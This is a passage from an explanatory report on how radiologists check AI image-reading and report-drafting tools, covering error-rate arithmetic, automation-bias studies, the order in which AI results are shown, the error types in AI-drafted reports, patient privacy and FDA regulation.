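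The table adds two tools with different error rates. All the figures are illustrative.

| Tool's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs wrongly overridden (*o*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% |

Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*, the share of the tool's errors that the doctor corrects, is greater than *o*(1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the tool's error rate and *o* is the share of correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overrides. A doctor who wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs has to correct more than 38% of the errors if the tool has a 5% error rate, and more than 18% if it has a 10% error rate. If the tool has a 1% error rate, her review would add errors even if she corrected every mistake, because in 1,000 outputs she would fix 10 wrong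 ones and wrongly change about 20 correct ones.

The evidence on how tools perform in new settings matters for supervision because the same doctor's review helps more when the tool is less accurate, and a hospital often doesn't know how accurate a tool is on its own patients. Review is therefore partly a safeguard against a tool that performs worse than advertised. The case for review is weaker if local testing and monitoring show that the tool's error rate is very low.

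The formula treats all errors as equal, but some matter more than others. If the doctor mostly corrected missed cancers and mostly introduced false alarms that a second scan would settle, many patients would accept more errors in total. Brady and colleagues recommend that buyers consider the impact of each kind of error as well as its frequency. They also distinguish noticing an error from correcting it. A doctor who notices 75% of a tool's errors and corrects 80% of those has a *c* of 60%.

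A doctor's *c* and *o* can also change. Automation bias lowers *c*, because a radiologist who has seen a tool be right hundreds of times may stop checking it properly. Distrust of the tool raises *o*, because she may reject good advice. Brady and colleagues warn that heavy workloads and burnout can make both problems worse. They also acknowledge that recent studies have raised doubts about whether a doctor and a tool together are reliably more accurate, so at least some of the colleges' experts recognise that the benefit of review has to be measured.

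### Are the colleges protecting their members' work?

A sceptic could say that the colleges' advice is self-serving, since they represent doctors and have concluded that doctors must check the machines. Some hospital managers would like to employ fewer radiologists. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said AI could replace many of them, with large savings, if regulation allowed it. Under his plan for breast screening, a radiologist would look only at the mammograms that the software flagged as abnormal, Futurism reported. Katz did not accuse the colleges of acting in bad faith, but a rule that a radiologist must review every image would prevent most of the savings he described.

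The colleges have an interest in the outcome. For example, the American parameter requires the end-user to be a physician, which keeps the work with doctors. In *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the Royal College of Radiologists and two other British bodies asked for continued oversight by clinicians and for funding to train and employ more staff.

Radiologists have plenty of work, which is the best reply to the suggestion that they defend supervision to protect their jobs. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK is short of 2,300 radiologists and 230 clinical oncologists, and it wants the health service to use AI more widely where it improves productivity. Supervision also takes up its members' time, and in its 2024 census, 37% of radiology departments said that AI had increased their workload. However, the shortage is the College's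 own estimate, and it also weakens the College's case for supervision, because radiologists could spend the time they use to check a reliable tool on scans that nobody has read.

A college can be right whatever its motives, and hospitals that stand to save money have an interest too. It is more useful to ask whether the college would change its position if the evidence changed. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that autonomous AI could in time play a greater role in diagnosis, and it wants stronger evidence for tools that are more autonomous or could affect patients more. RANZCR is easier to accuse of self-interest, because its summary says that humans must stay involved however advanced the technology becomes.

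## How should a radiologist check a tool that reads images, and does checking catch its errors?

A radiologist's way of working, such as whether she sees a tool's answer before forming her own opinion, affects how many of the tool's mistakes she corrects. In experiments, wrong advice misled many radiologists, particularly the less experienced ones.

### Reviewing a single scan

Suppose a man has an MRI scan of the arteries in his brain because two close relatives had aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Software marks possible aneurysms on the scan, and a radiologist writes the report.

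The radiologist should first check that the software has finished analyzing the images, because it may have rejected them or still be processing them. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to show this status and the reason for any rejection, such as poor image quality.

The Royal College of Radiologists dealt with the same problem in the 2026 consultation draft of its guidance on reporting workflows. Under the draft, a scan joins the radiologist's worklist only after the AI system sends a message that it has finished its analysis. The College calls this message essential for patient safety. A department that works this way needs a fallback for when the AI system fails, or scans could wait without anyone knowing. The final guidance of October 2026 may differ.

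The radiologist must also consider whether the tool suits this patient. If the manufacturer tested it only on people who had never had brain surgery, a clear result would mean little for a man with a metal clip on one of his arteries. The draft requires every result to come with a statement of the tool's limitations, including its sensitivity and specificity for each abnormality. She should also know what kind of tool it is, because the American College of Radiology advises against treating a triage tool's output as a diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it that way.

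Then she reads the whole scan, including the arteries without a mark and everything the software does not look for.

If the radiologist sees an aneurysm that the tool did not mark, she can still report it. If the tool has marked a spot that looks normal to her, she should recheck the original images, view the artery from other angles and look at any earlier scans. Normal anatomy often explains false marks. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, attributed ten false marks to normal anatomy: five loops in an artery, three funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two small branches. If the radiologist can identify the structure, she has a good reason to dismiss the mark. Otherwise, she can ask a colleague or recommend another scan.

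A radiologist can be uncomfortable dismissing a mark even when she is fairly sure it is wrong. Two of the nine radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that a positive AI result unsettled referring doctors, so radiologists had to justify disagreeing with the AI.

Finally, she records the software's finding and her own judgment of it. The American College of Radiology asks practices to consider whether the report should include the AI output and whether the radiologist agreed with it. Some states may require by law that the output be included. In draft reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists proposed that reports make clear which content came from AI and which from the author. For the man's scan, a useful note might read: "Software marked a possible aneurysm on the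 right middle cerebral artery. On review, this is a normal widening at the origin of a branch." The next radiologist to see the mark would then know that someone had already considered it. Many departments will also want to log the override to count how often the tool is wrong.

### What a flag means when disease is rare

The radiologist needs a rough idea of how likely a flag is to be correct. If 1% of 10,000 scans show a disease, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 90 of the 100 scans with the disease and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 scans without the disease, or 495. Of the 585 flags, only 90 are correct, or about 15%.

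The same tool gives very different results when the disease is more or less common:

| Share of patients with the disease | Flags in 10,000 scans | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 2% | 1 |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% | 100 |

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

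where *p* is the share of patients with the disease, *s* is the sensitivity and *q* is the specificity. A statement of sensitivity and specificity, as the British draft requires, is therefore only half of what the radiologist needs. A department that also told her how common the disease was among its own patients would help her more.

The example also shows why a tool's false alarms are much easier to catch than its misses. If the radiologist reviewed only the 585 flagged scans, she could in principle dismiss all 495 false alarms, but she would find none of the 10 missed cases. Those are among the 9,415 scans the tool cleared, and only about one patient in 940 in that group has the disease. To find them, she has to read thousands of normal scans as carefully as she would without the tool. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* describes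 a similar problem: radiologists have to evaluate every AI decision even though the vast majority will be right. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, told the newspaper that this required a radical change of mindset.

Sorting the worklist can further complicate checking. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study of how radiologists read mammograms with AI support, points out that a list of suspicious scans contains more cancer than usual, and that this may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls a scan abnormal. The reverse could presumably happen with a list of scans that the tool has rated as low risk, where most of its misses would be.

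### When to show the AI result

A department can show the AI result before, during or after the radiologist's own reading.

Looking at the software's marks before the original images can save time. When Kim and colleagues told readers to do this, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. But the radiologist then starts her search from the software's answer. Many of the readers assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

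If the tool's result is available during the reading, the radiologist can decide when to look at it. In practice, this may not differ much from showing her the result first, because a busy radiologist can turn on the tool's marks as soon as she opens the scan.

Showing the tool's result after the radiologist has read the image lets her form an independent opinion, but she still has to do a full reading. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prospective study of breast screening that used this order. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If both considered it clear but the AI tool flagged it, another reader made the final decision. The programme found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls, and 83% of the additional cancers were invasive. Used this way, the tool checks the radiologists' readings but doesn't reduce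 their work.

The same review also describes a simulation based on more than 280,000 mammograms. AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first, and another radiologist read the mammogram when the two disagreed. This maintained screening performance and cut second human readings by up to 87%. In a real programme, though, the tool's agreement would count as a second opinion only if the first radiologist had not already seen its answer.

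#### The British draft and its advice on trainees

The Royal College of Radiologists' draft requires the AI result to be available before a radiologist starts reading, but it doesn't require her to look at it first. A department could therefore keep the result hidden until she has read the scan.

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that trainees form their own interpretation first and then see the AI marks for learning and feedback. The first edition of its guidance, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), had no separate section on trainees.

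Whether a department can follow this advice depends on the file format. Some formats store the marks as a separate layer that the viewer can switch on and off. Another, secondary capture, produces an image with the marks permanently drawn on it. The College warns that a trainee cannot "unsee" these marks, which creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer seen. However, the same draft's technical appendix accepts secondary capture for now, so a department could meet the technical requirements with a system that makes the advice on trainees hard to follow.

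The draft also covers the rare case in which a radiologist reports a scan before the AI result arrives. She may then want to look at the images again and change the report if necessary. The College reminds her to reassess the scan independently, because she could anchor on the tool's answer. She could also anchor on her own first opinion and dismiss a correct flag, so reading the scan first does not fully prevent anchoring.

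### How readers respond to wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, summarises a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

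| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Experience seems to have helped less with the more dangerous error, in which the advice made a mammogram look less suspicious than it was. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that readers at all levels were equally susceptible to this error.

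The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the very experienced radiologists rated about 29% of them wrongly, which is barely better than the suggestions alone. The inexperienced radiologists rated about 38% wrongly, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion.

That comparison is a little unfair to the readers, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart and some of the wrong ratings might not have changed a patient's care. Most hospitals would also probably not accept a real tool whose suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. These figures also don't show how well the readers would have rated the same mammograms without advice.

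Kim and colleagues made that comparison. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the help of commercial software and once without. Three were residents with no more than a year's experience of brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. On 10 of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

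The residents gave 19 of their 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots as "certainly not an aneurysm" without the software, but only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, instead of 9. The qualified radiologists were less affected, with 14 such ratings instead of 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The neuroradiologists gave 19 both times. Even without the software, they had some doubt about the other 11, so some of the structures that the software falsely marked may also be hard for neuroradiologists to judge.

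The software also helped the residents the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although this fall could be due to chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%. A department that looked only at these averages would see better detection with no loss of specificity, and would overlook the extra scans that the residents recommended.

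The study had only three readers at each level. Two senior neuroradiologists decided which aneurysms were real, and only one patient had the more definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries using injected dye. The experiment concentrated on false alarms, so it provides little evidence on whether a radiologist would find an aneurysm that the software missed.

Larger studies have found that AI improves radiologists' accuracy overall. In one, 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 MRI scans for prostate cancer. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. This is good evidence that the tool helps readers, but it does not show that they catch its errors. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a radiologist could accept nearly all of its mistakes and still be more accurate than without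 it.

Better tools may make errors harder to catch. The same review describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of which showed a cancerous nodule. A more accurate AI model improved their performance more than a less accurate one, but it also made them more likely to accept its suggestions. It is sensible to rely more on a better tool, but doing so leaves less protection when the tool is wrong.

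### Ignoring correct advice

Radiologists can also trust a tool too little. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the tool suggested the correct rating for most of the mammograms, but radiologists gave a different rating for about one in five of those. Some of these differences may have been reasonable disagreements over a borderline category, but the radiologists' errors did not come only from following bad advice.

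Distrust of AI and a habit of ignoring computer warnings may contribute to radiologists ignoring correct flags. During planning for *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, a senior radiologist told the researchers that many colleagues had been disappointed by earlier detection software and could be prejudiced against AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites an international survey of 1,041 radiologists and residents in which 37% named a lack of trust among those involved as a hurdle to using AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told El Espectador that doctors disregard about half of the warnings from electronic health records, such as those about drug interactions. Neither figure measures how often radiologists ignore correct flags from AI.

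Radiologists have reason to distrust a tool's flags when a disease is rare, because most of the flags can be wrong. If only 15% are correct, a radiologist who checks them all will find a false alarm more than five times as often as a real case, and she may well start to dismiss flags too quickly. Suppose she would find 80 of 100 diseased patients on her own, and the tool flags 18 of the 20 she would miss. If she takes every correct flag seriously, she finds 98. If she dismisses half of the correct flags on the cases she had missed, she finds 89 and loses half of the tool's benefit.

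*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* suggests that an expert radiologist who at first distrusts a tool may come to rely on it too heavily as she gets used to it and loses confidence in her own reading. The results of a single test of how well a department's radiologists handle AI advice could therefore go out of date, even if the tool never changes.

### Loss of skill

Experienced radiologists who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it, and trainees may never fully acquire it.

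The evidence that AI tools harm radiology training is mostly indirect. One review warns that tools for finding lung nodules or bleeding in the brain could prevent trainees from learning how to search an image. When a triage tool flags a scan and moves it to the top of the list, the trainee knows that something is probably wrong before she opens it, and loses the chance to find it herself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainees, stresses that learning to read mammograms reliably requires repeated practice. These are good reasons to expect a problem, but they do not show how large it is or how quickly it develops.

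The Munich results show how a department could overlook its residents' dependence on the software. The residents found all the aneurysms with the software but only 69% without it. A department that assessed them only with the software would see perfect sensitivity. The gap would become apparent when the software failed or missed an aneurysm. A department that wants to know whether its trainees can supervise the tool should test them regularly without it, and the same would be useful for qualified radiologists.

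### Do the proposed remedies work?

**Reading the image before seeing the AI result** is the most direct protection against anchoring on a wrong answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from the errors readers make when they see the AI result first, since neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared the two orders. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends it only for trainees, who appear to be the most vulnerable. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment also made many mistakes, so it may be worth extending to them, at least where a miss would be serious. The main drawback is time. If a department adopted AI to shorten reading times, as it did in Munich, reading first would give up at least some of the saving.

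**Confidence scores.** If a tool scores one mark at 90% and another at 30%, the scores could help the radiologist decide which mark needs more attention. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to provide such scores where regulations allow. They are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 90 of every 100 marks scored at 90% are correct. Scores that are accurate in a specialist hospital may be too high in a clinic where the disease is rarer. Even accurate scores would not help the radiologist find a nodule that the tool had not marked.

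The evidence is mixed on whether a tool's explanations help the clinicians who use it. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but it tested only four radiologists, all from one institute. They classified cropped images of suspicious lesions, so they did not have to search for the lesions themselves. In a randomised study of clinicians described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, systematically biased AI predictions reduced accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations did not prevent this.

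The two findings may be compatible, because an explanation could help a doctor make better use of a tool that is usually right without helping her notice when it is wrong. Many explanations of image-reading tools are heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Some methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 on chest X-rays on one measure of how well the coloured area matches the actual abnormality, where 1 is perfect. A radiologist who used such a map to check a result could easily look in the wrong place.

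**Training.** The Royal College of Radiologists wants doctors to learn about a tool's limitations before a department starts to use it, and the American College of Radiology recommends teaching common pitfalls. To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with 10 correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five scans on which the software had correctly marked an aneurysm. A vendor's demonstration showing only successes could have the same effect, so training should include scans that the tool got wrong, preferably from the department's own patients. This is an inference, as the experiments did not test whether such training helps readers catch errors.

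**Alerts after the report.** *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes another approach, in which software compares the radiologist's finished report with the AI result and alerts her only if they disagree. She reads the scan without seeing any marks and does not have to remember to check the AI result afterwards. But false alarms could still be a nuisance. In the example of 10,000 scans, a radiologist who made no mistakes would receive 505 alerts, 495 for healthy patients the tool had flagged and 10 for diseased patients it had missed. If she missed 10 of the 100 diseased patients herself, the tool might flag 9 of them, so fewer than one alert in 50 would point to a case she had missed. A higher threshold for flags would reduce the number of alerts, but the software would then catch fewer of her mistakes.

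## How should AI-written reports and summaries be checked?

Generative tools produce sentences instead of marks on an image. A one-paragraph draft report can contain a dozen claims about the lungs, heart, bones and last year's scan, and any of them could be wrong. How a doctor should check them depends on what information the tool had.

### Four uses of generative tools

| Use | What the model receives | What it produces | What the doctor compares it with |
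|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report from images | The new images, often an earlier scan and some clinical details | A description of the findings | The new and earlier images |
| Summarising dictated findings | The radiologist's own words | The impression, a short conclusion at the end of the report | Her findings and the referring doctor's question |
| Condensing a patient's record | Letters, test results and earlier reports | A short history | The original documents |
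| Rewriting a report for the patient | The signed report | A version in everyday language | The signed report |

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital group based in Chicago, built a model that drafts reports for all its plain X-rays. The model receives the new X-ray, one earlier study, the type of examination, the reason for it and the radiologist's name (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*). It cannot account for other earlier X-rays, or for an operation that the referring doctor did not mention.

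Tools that write the impression usually work from the radiologist's findings without analyzing the image. If the radiologist missed a fracture, even an accurate summary of her findings will omit it. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026) describes software that sorts dictated findings into the sections of a report, drafts the impression, and adds the practice's standard follow-up advice when a finding calls for it. The radiologist should check that the impression includes every important finding, that "possible" has not become "definite", and that the advice suits the patient. For instance, standard advice on small lung nodules found by chance is generally not meant for people who already have cancer.

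A summary of a patient's record is harder to check, because a full check means reading the whole record, which the summary was meant to save the doctor from doing. She can at least look up the facts that would change her decision. For example, before planning radiotherapy, an oncologist should confirm in the original documents whether the patient has already had radiation to the same part of the body. If the summary left out earlier treatment, the new plan could raise the total dose to the spinal cord above a safe level.

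A plain-language version for the patient should keep the signed report's meaning and advice. If it mentions no sign of cancer but leaves out the recommendation for another scan in six months, the patient may never book the scan. The American College of Radiology warns that a wrong AI result in a patient portal could cause anxiety or lead someone to act on it. It also asks practices to consider what parents and adolescents will see there.

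There is less evidence for these text-only uses than for drafts generated from images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that models can turn free text into structured reports in several languages while staying close to the original. However, the studies behind this finding used carefully selected reports and did not test safety in clinical use.

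### Errors that read well

An AI-written draft can include a finding that isn't in the image, often called a hallucination, or omit one that is. It can also put a real finding on the wrong side of the body or compare the scan with the wrong earlier scan.

*RadMatch* (2026), a project on automated ways of grading reports, had four radiologists mark whatever they thought was wrong in chest and abdominal reports containing planted errors. Of the 1,582 errors they logged, 57% were invented findings, 14% expressed the wrong degree of certainty and 9% were omissions. Wrong locations, comparisons and measurements each made up 2% to 6%. These shares depend partly on which errors the researchers planted, so the mix in real drafts may differ.

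The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists considered only 29% of the errors significant. Many invented findings were harmless. The radiologists who graded reports for *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) counted an error as significant if it could compromise the patient's safety or care. An error about a tube with its tip in the wrong vein met that definition. Missing a hiatus hernia after surgery was not significant, though the report still needed correcting.

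Omissions are hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what is absent, as *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools, points out. Omissions may also be common. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, tested a report-writing model that found 62.6% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. After training on more than 150,000 of the company's own examinations, the model found 80.8%, so it still missed about one in five.

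A report that names the wrong side of the body can read as smoothly as a correct one. Software that examines only the text can detect when the findings mention the left kidney and the impression mentions the right, but not when both name the wrong kidney. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a tool by Kathait and colleagues that can also examine the images. The review gives the tool's accuracy on side errors as 97.4% with text alone and 98.3% with text and images.

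A comparison can be misleading even when the date is right. A nodule that has grown slowly over three years may look unchanged since last month. If the model received only last month's scan, it could correctly describe the nodule as stable since then, and the referring doctor could conclude that it was harmless.

A well-written report can still be wrong. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators struggled to tell a model's reports from published ones by their style, but at least three of the experts preferred the model's report in only 15.3% of comparisons. A trainee who is unsure of a finding will often write hesitantly or ask for help, whereas a model can describe a nonexistent finding in the language of an experienced radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such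 fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Draft reports in use

Two recent studies tested AI-drafted reports in clinical practice. At Northwestern, radiologists could open the draft as a template and edit it. In three Chinese hospitals, Bai and colleagues had two junior radiologists report each chest X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised the reports.

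Two smaller studies were simulations. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited draft reports that researchers had written with GPT-4, a large language model. The researchers had inserted one to three errors in half of the drafts. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a model suggested parts of the report while three other radiologists wrote it.

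| Study | Size | Time per report | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 11,980 X-rays with drafts and 11,980 without | 189 to 160 seconds | No difference found in a blinded review of 800 reports |
| Bai and colleagues | 296 patients | 148 to 121 seconds | Higher scores with drafts |
| *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* | 3 radiologists | 573 to 435 seconds | No loss of accuracy found |
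| *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* | 3 radiologists, 50 X-rays | 8% less writing time, possibly due to chance | No change found |

The Northwestern study is the best evidence from ordinary practice, and its radiologists clearly edited the drafts rather than just signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, they added, removed or replaced words equal to 31% of the draft's length. For other X-rays the figure was 63%, although some of these edits were probably stylistic.

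The study is less reassuring about rare, serious errors. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without, but these counts miss errors that no one noticed. The blinded review covered 400 reports of each kind, so if the rate of serious errors had doubled from 2% to 4%, reviewers would have been expected to find 16 instead of 8, a difference too small to rule out chance. The reviewers also agreed only moderately, giving the same clinical score to about 61% of reports.

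The time saving is also uncertain, averaging 29 seconds with a margin of error of about 21 seconds either way. The study was not randomised, and because the draft was optional, radiologists may have used it more often for X-rays that suited it.

Bai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that drafts help junior radiologists, because both groups read the same patients' X-rays. The scores are for the juniors' reports before the senior radiologist corrected them, so they don't show whether fewer errors reached patients.

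In the study of partial suggestions, radiologists who accepted more of them saved more time, up to 27%. This is a problem for supervision because some of the time saved could come from checking less. A department that judged radiologists by their speed with AI drafts could reward those who accepted too much.

Manufacturers claim larger benefits. Harrison.ai reported 49% less reporting time in a pilot study, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The company also found that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026) reports rates of significant error comparable to or lower than those in radiologists' original reports. The company tested its models on scans that radiologists had already read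 without AI, so it could not measure how often radiologists correct a wrong draft. Independent researchers have not confirmed either company's figures.

### How many errors does the reviewer miss?

The two clinical studies did not count the wrong statements that radiologists left in the drafts, but experiments with planted errors give a rough idea of how often such errors are missed. The review of agentic AI describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues introduced omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups into radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while a group of residents and less senior specialists found 80.0%.

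The results of *RadMatch* are similar. In reports with five to seven planted errors, the radiologists logged an average of 4.2, or at most 84% of those present. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, so they rarely objected to correct text.

These radiologists were looking for errors. A radiologist who had a full worklist and had just read a series of good drafts would probably find fewer. If one draft in ten contained an important error and she caught 80% of them, 20 of every 1,000 signed reports would still contain one.

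Using AI drafts isn't necessarily worse than working without AI. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large study in which evaluators identified missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. They identified false findings in 11.3% and 9.7% of ratings, respectively. A draft can also reveal a human mistake. Northwestern's researchers describe a patient whom an emergency department sent home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung. Their model flagged the X-ray, but it was running in the background and alerted nobody. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had reviewed the image.

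A trial should compare reports that radiologists write themselves with AI drafts that they have corrected. It would need to use real AI drafts, establish the correct findings independently, and count the important errors left in the signed reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* also calls for a large clinical trial with real drafts.

### What to check before signing

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation document requires radiologists to check reports from large language models for accuracy and context. It doesn't set out a method, but radiologists could base one on the models' typical errors.

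As with a detection tool, the radiologist should look at the image and decide what to report before opening the AI-written draft. This should make omissions in the draft easier to notice.

She then compares each sentence with the image. A phrase such as "no collapsed lung" deserves as much attention as an abnormal finding. In Northwestern's background test, the system failed to flag nine of the 33 collapsed lungs that needed an urgent alert, and its drafts for those nine described no significant collapse. Radiologists had called eight of the nine small, suspected or uncertain, which suggests that subtle cases need the most care.

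Left and right, measurements, tubes and comparison dates are worth checking separately, because one wrong word can change the patient's treatment. If the draft describes fluid around the left lung as smaller than before, the radiologist should open the earlier X-ray and check that it's the right one. Finally, she compares the impression with her corrected findings and the surgeon's question. If she deletes an invented pneumonia from the findings but leaves it in the impression, the surgeon may still prescribe antibiotics.

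Checking takes time, and a department should count that time when it calculates how much the tool saves. Software can help with the last read-through. In the experiment by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the planted errors and took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 seconds for the fastest human reader. But GPT-4 was given only the text, so it could not have replaced looking at the image.

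Review can be very effective when the doctor checking a note remembers the conversation it records. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not carry over to X-ray reports, since a radiologist checking a draft has to interpret the image, not just remember what someone said.

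### Patient data and public chatbots

RANZCR tells doctors to keep sensitive patient information out of public AI tools. Deleting the patient's name may not make a report anonymous. The Safe Harbor method in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also requires a hospital to remove record numbers, exact dates and other identifiers.

The American College of Radiology recommends this method, where feasible, for data that practices use to test or retrain a tool. If the data must include identifiable information, the practice should first sign an agreement with the manufacturer on how the data will be used. The College also recommends encrypting the data, limiting access to approved users and devices, and logging the data the tool uses. A radiologist who wants help with a report should therefore use a tool her hospital has approved under such terms. If she has already pasted an identifiable report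 into a public chatbot, she should tell the hospital's privacy officer.

A tool that protects patients' privacy can still produce incorrect output. The American parameter advises extra oversight for tools outside FDA regulation, including models that a hospital has built itself. Such a model may have had no outside testing, so the governance group has to do more of the work that a regulator would otherwise do. An institutional review board approved Northwestern's study and waived patient consent because collecting the data posed little risk.

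### How regulators treat report-drafting models

The American parameter states that no company was marketing general-purpose imaging models for use on patients in the United States. That still appeared to be true of models that draft reports in late 2026, but it is misleading about how much hospitals use them. Mosaic says that by 22 October its models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations under a research protocol, averaging more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists review, edit and sign these drafts.

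The FDA has given several AI tools that draft reports Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up its review of promising devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) names Cognita's chest X-ray model, which Mosaic uses, and Aidoc's First Read. Harrison.ai announced a designation for its drafting tool in November. The designation does not permit a company to sell the device, and by Harrison.ai's count only 16% of designated devices have gone on to get marketing authorisation. Aidoc (2026) listed errors, inconsistencies and automation bias as known risks of generative reporting in its announcement.

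The FDA has cleared at least one chest X-ray tool that uses a foundation model to find and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The clearance covers detection, so a hospital could not treat it as evidence that the same technology writes safe reports.

Tools that work only from the radiologist's words face lighter rules. On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on when software that supports clinical decisions is not a device. One of its examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then revises and finalises. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the FDA would have regulated that software under its 2022 guidance. To stay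 outside device regulation, a tool must not analyse images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations. Lotter warned that a professional could still miss a wrong recommendation.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It suggests testing a model's competence on benchmarks and then confirming it in clinical use, an approach loosely inspired by the training of doctors. It also suggests basing scrutiny on a tool's autonomy and the clinical significance of its output, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper imposes no new requirements, though an FDA official has said formal guidance is the goal.

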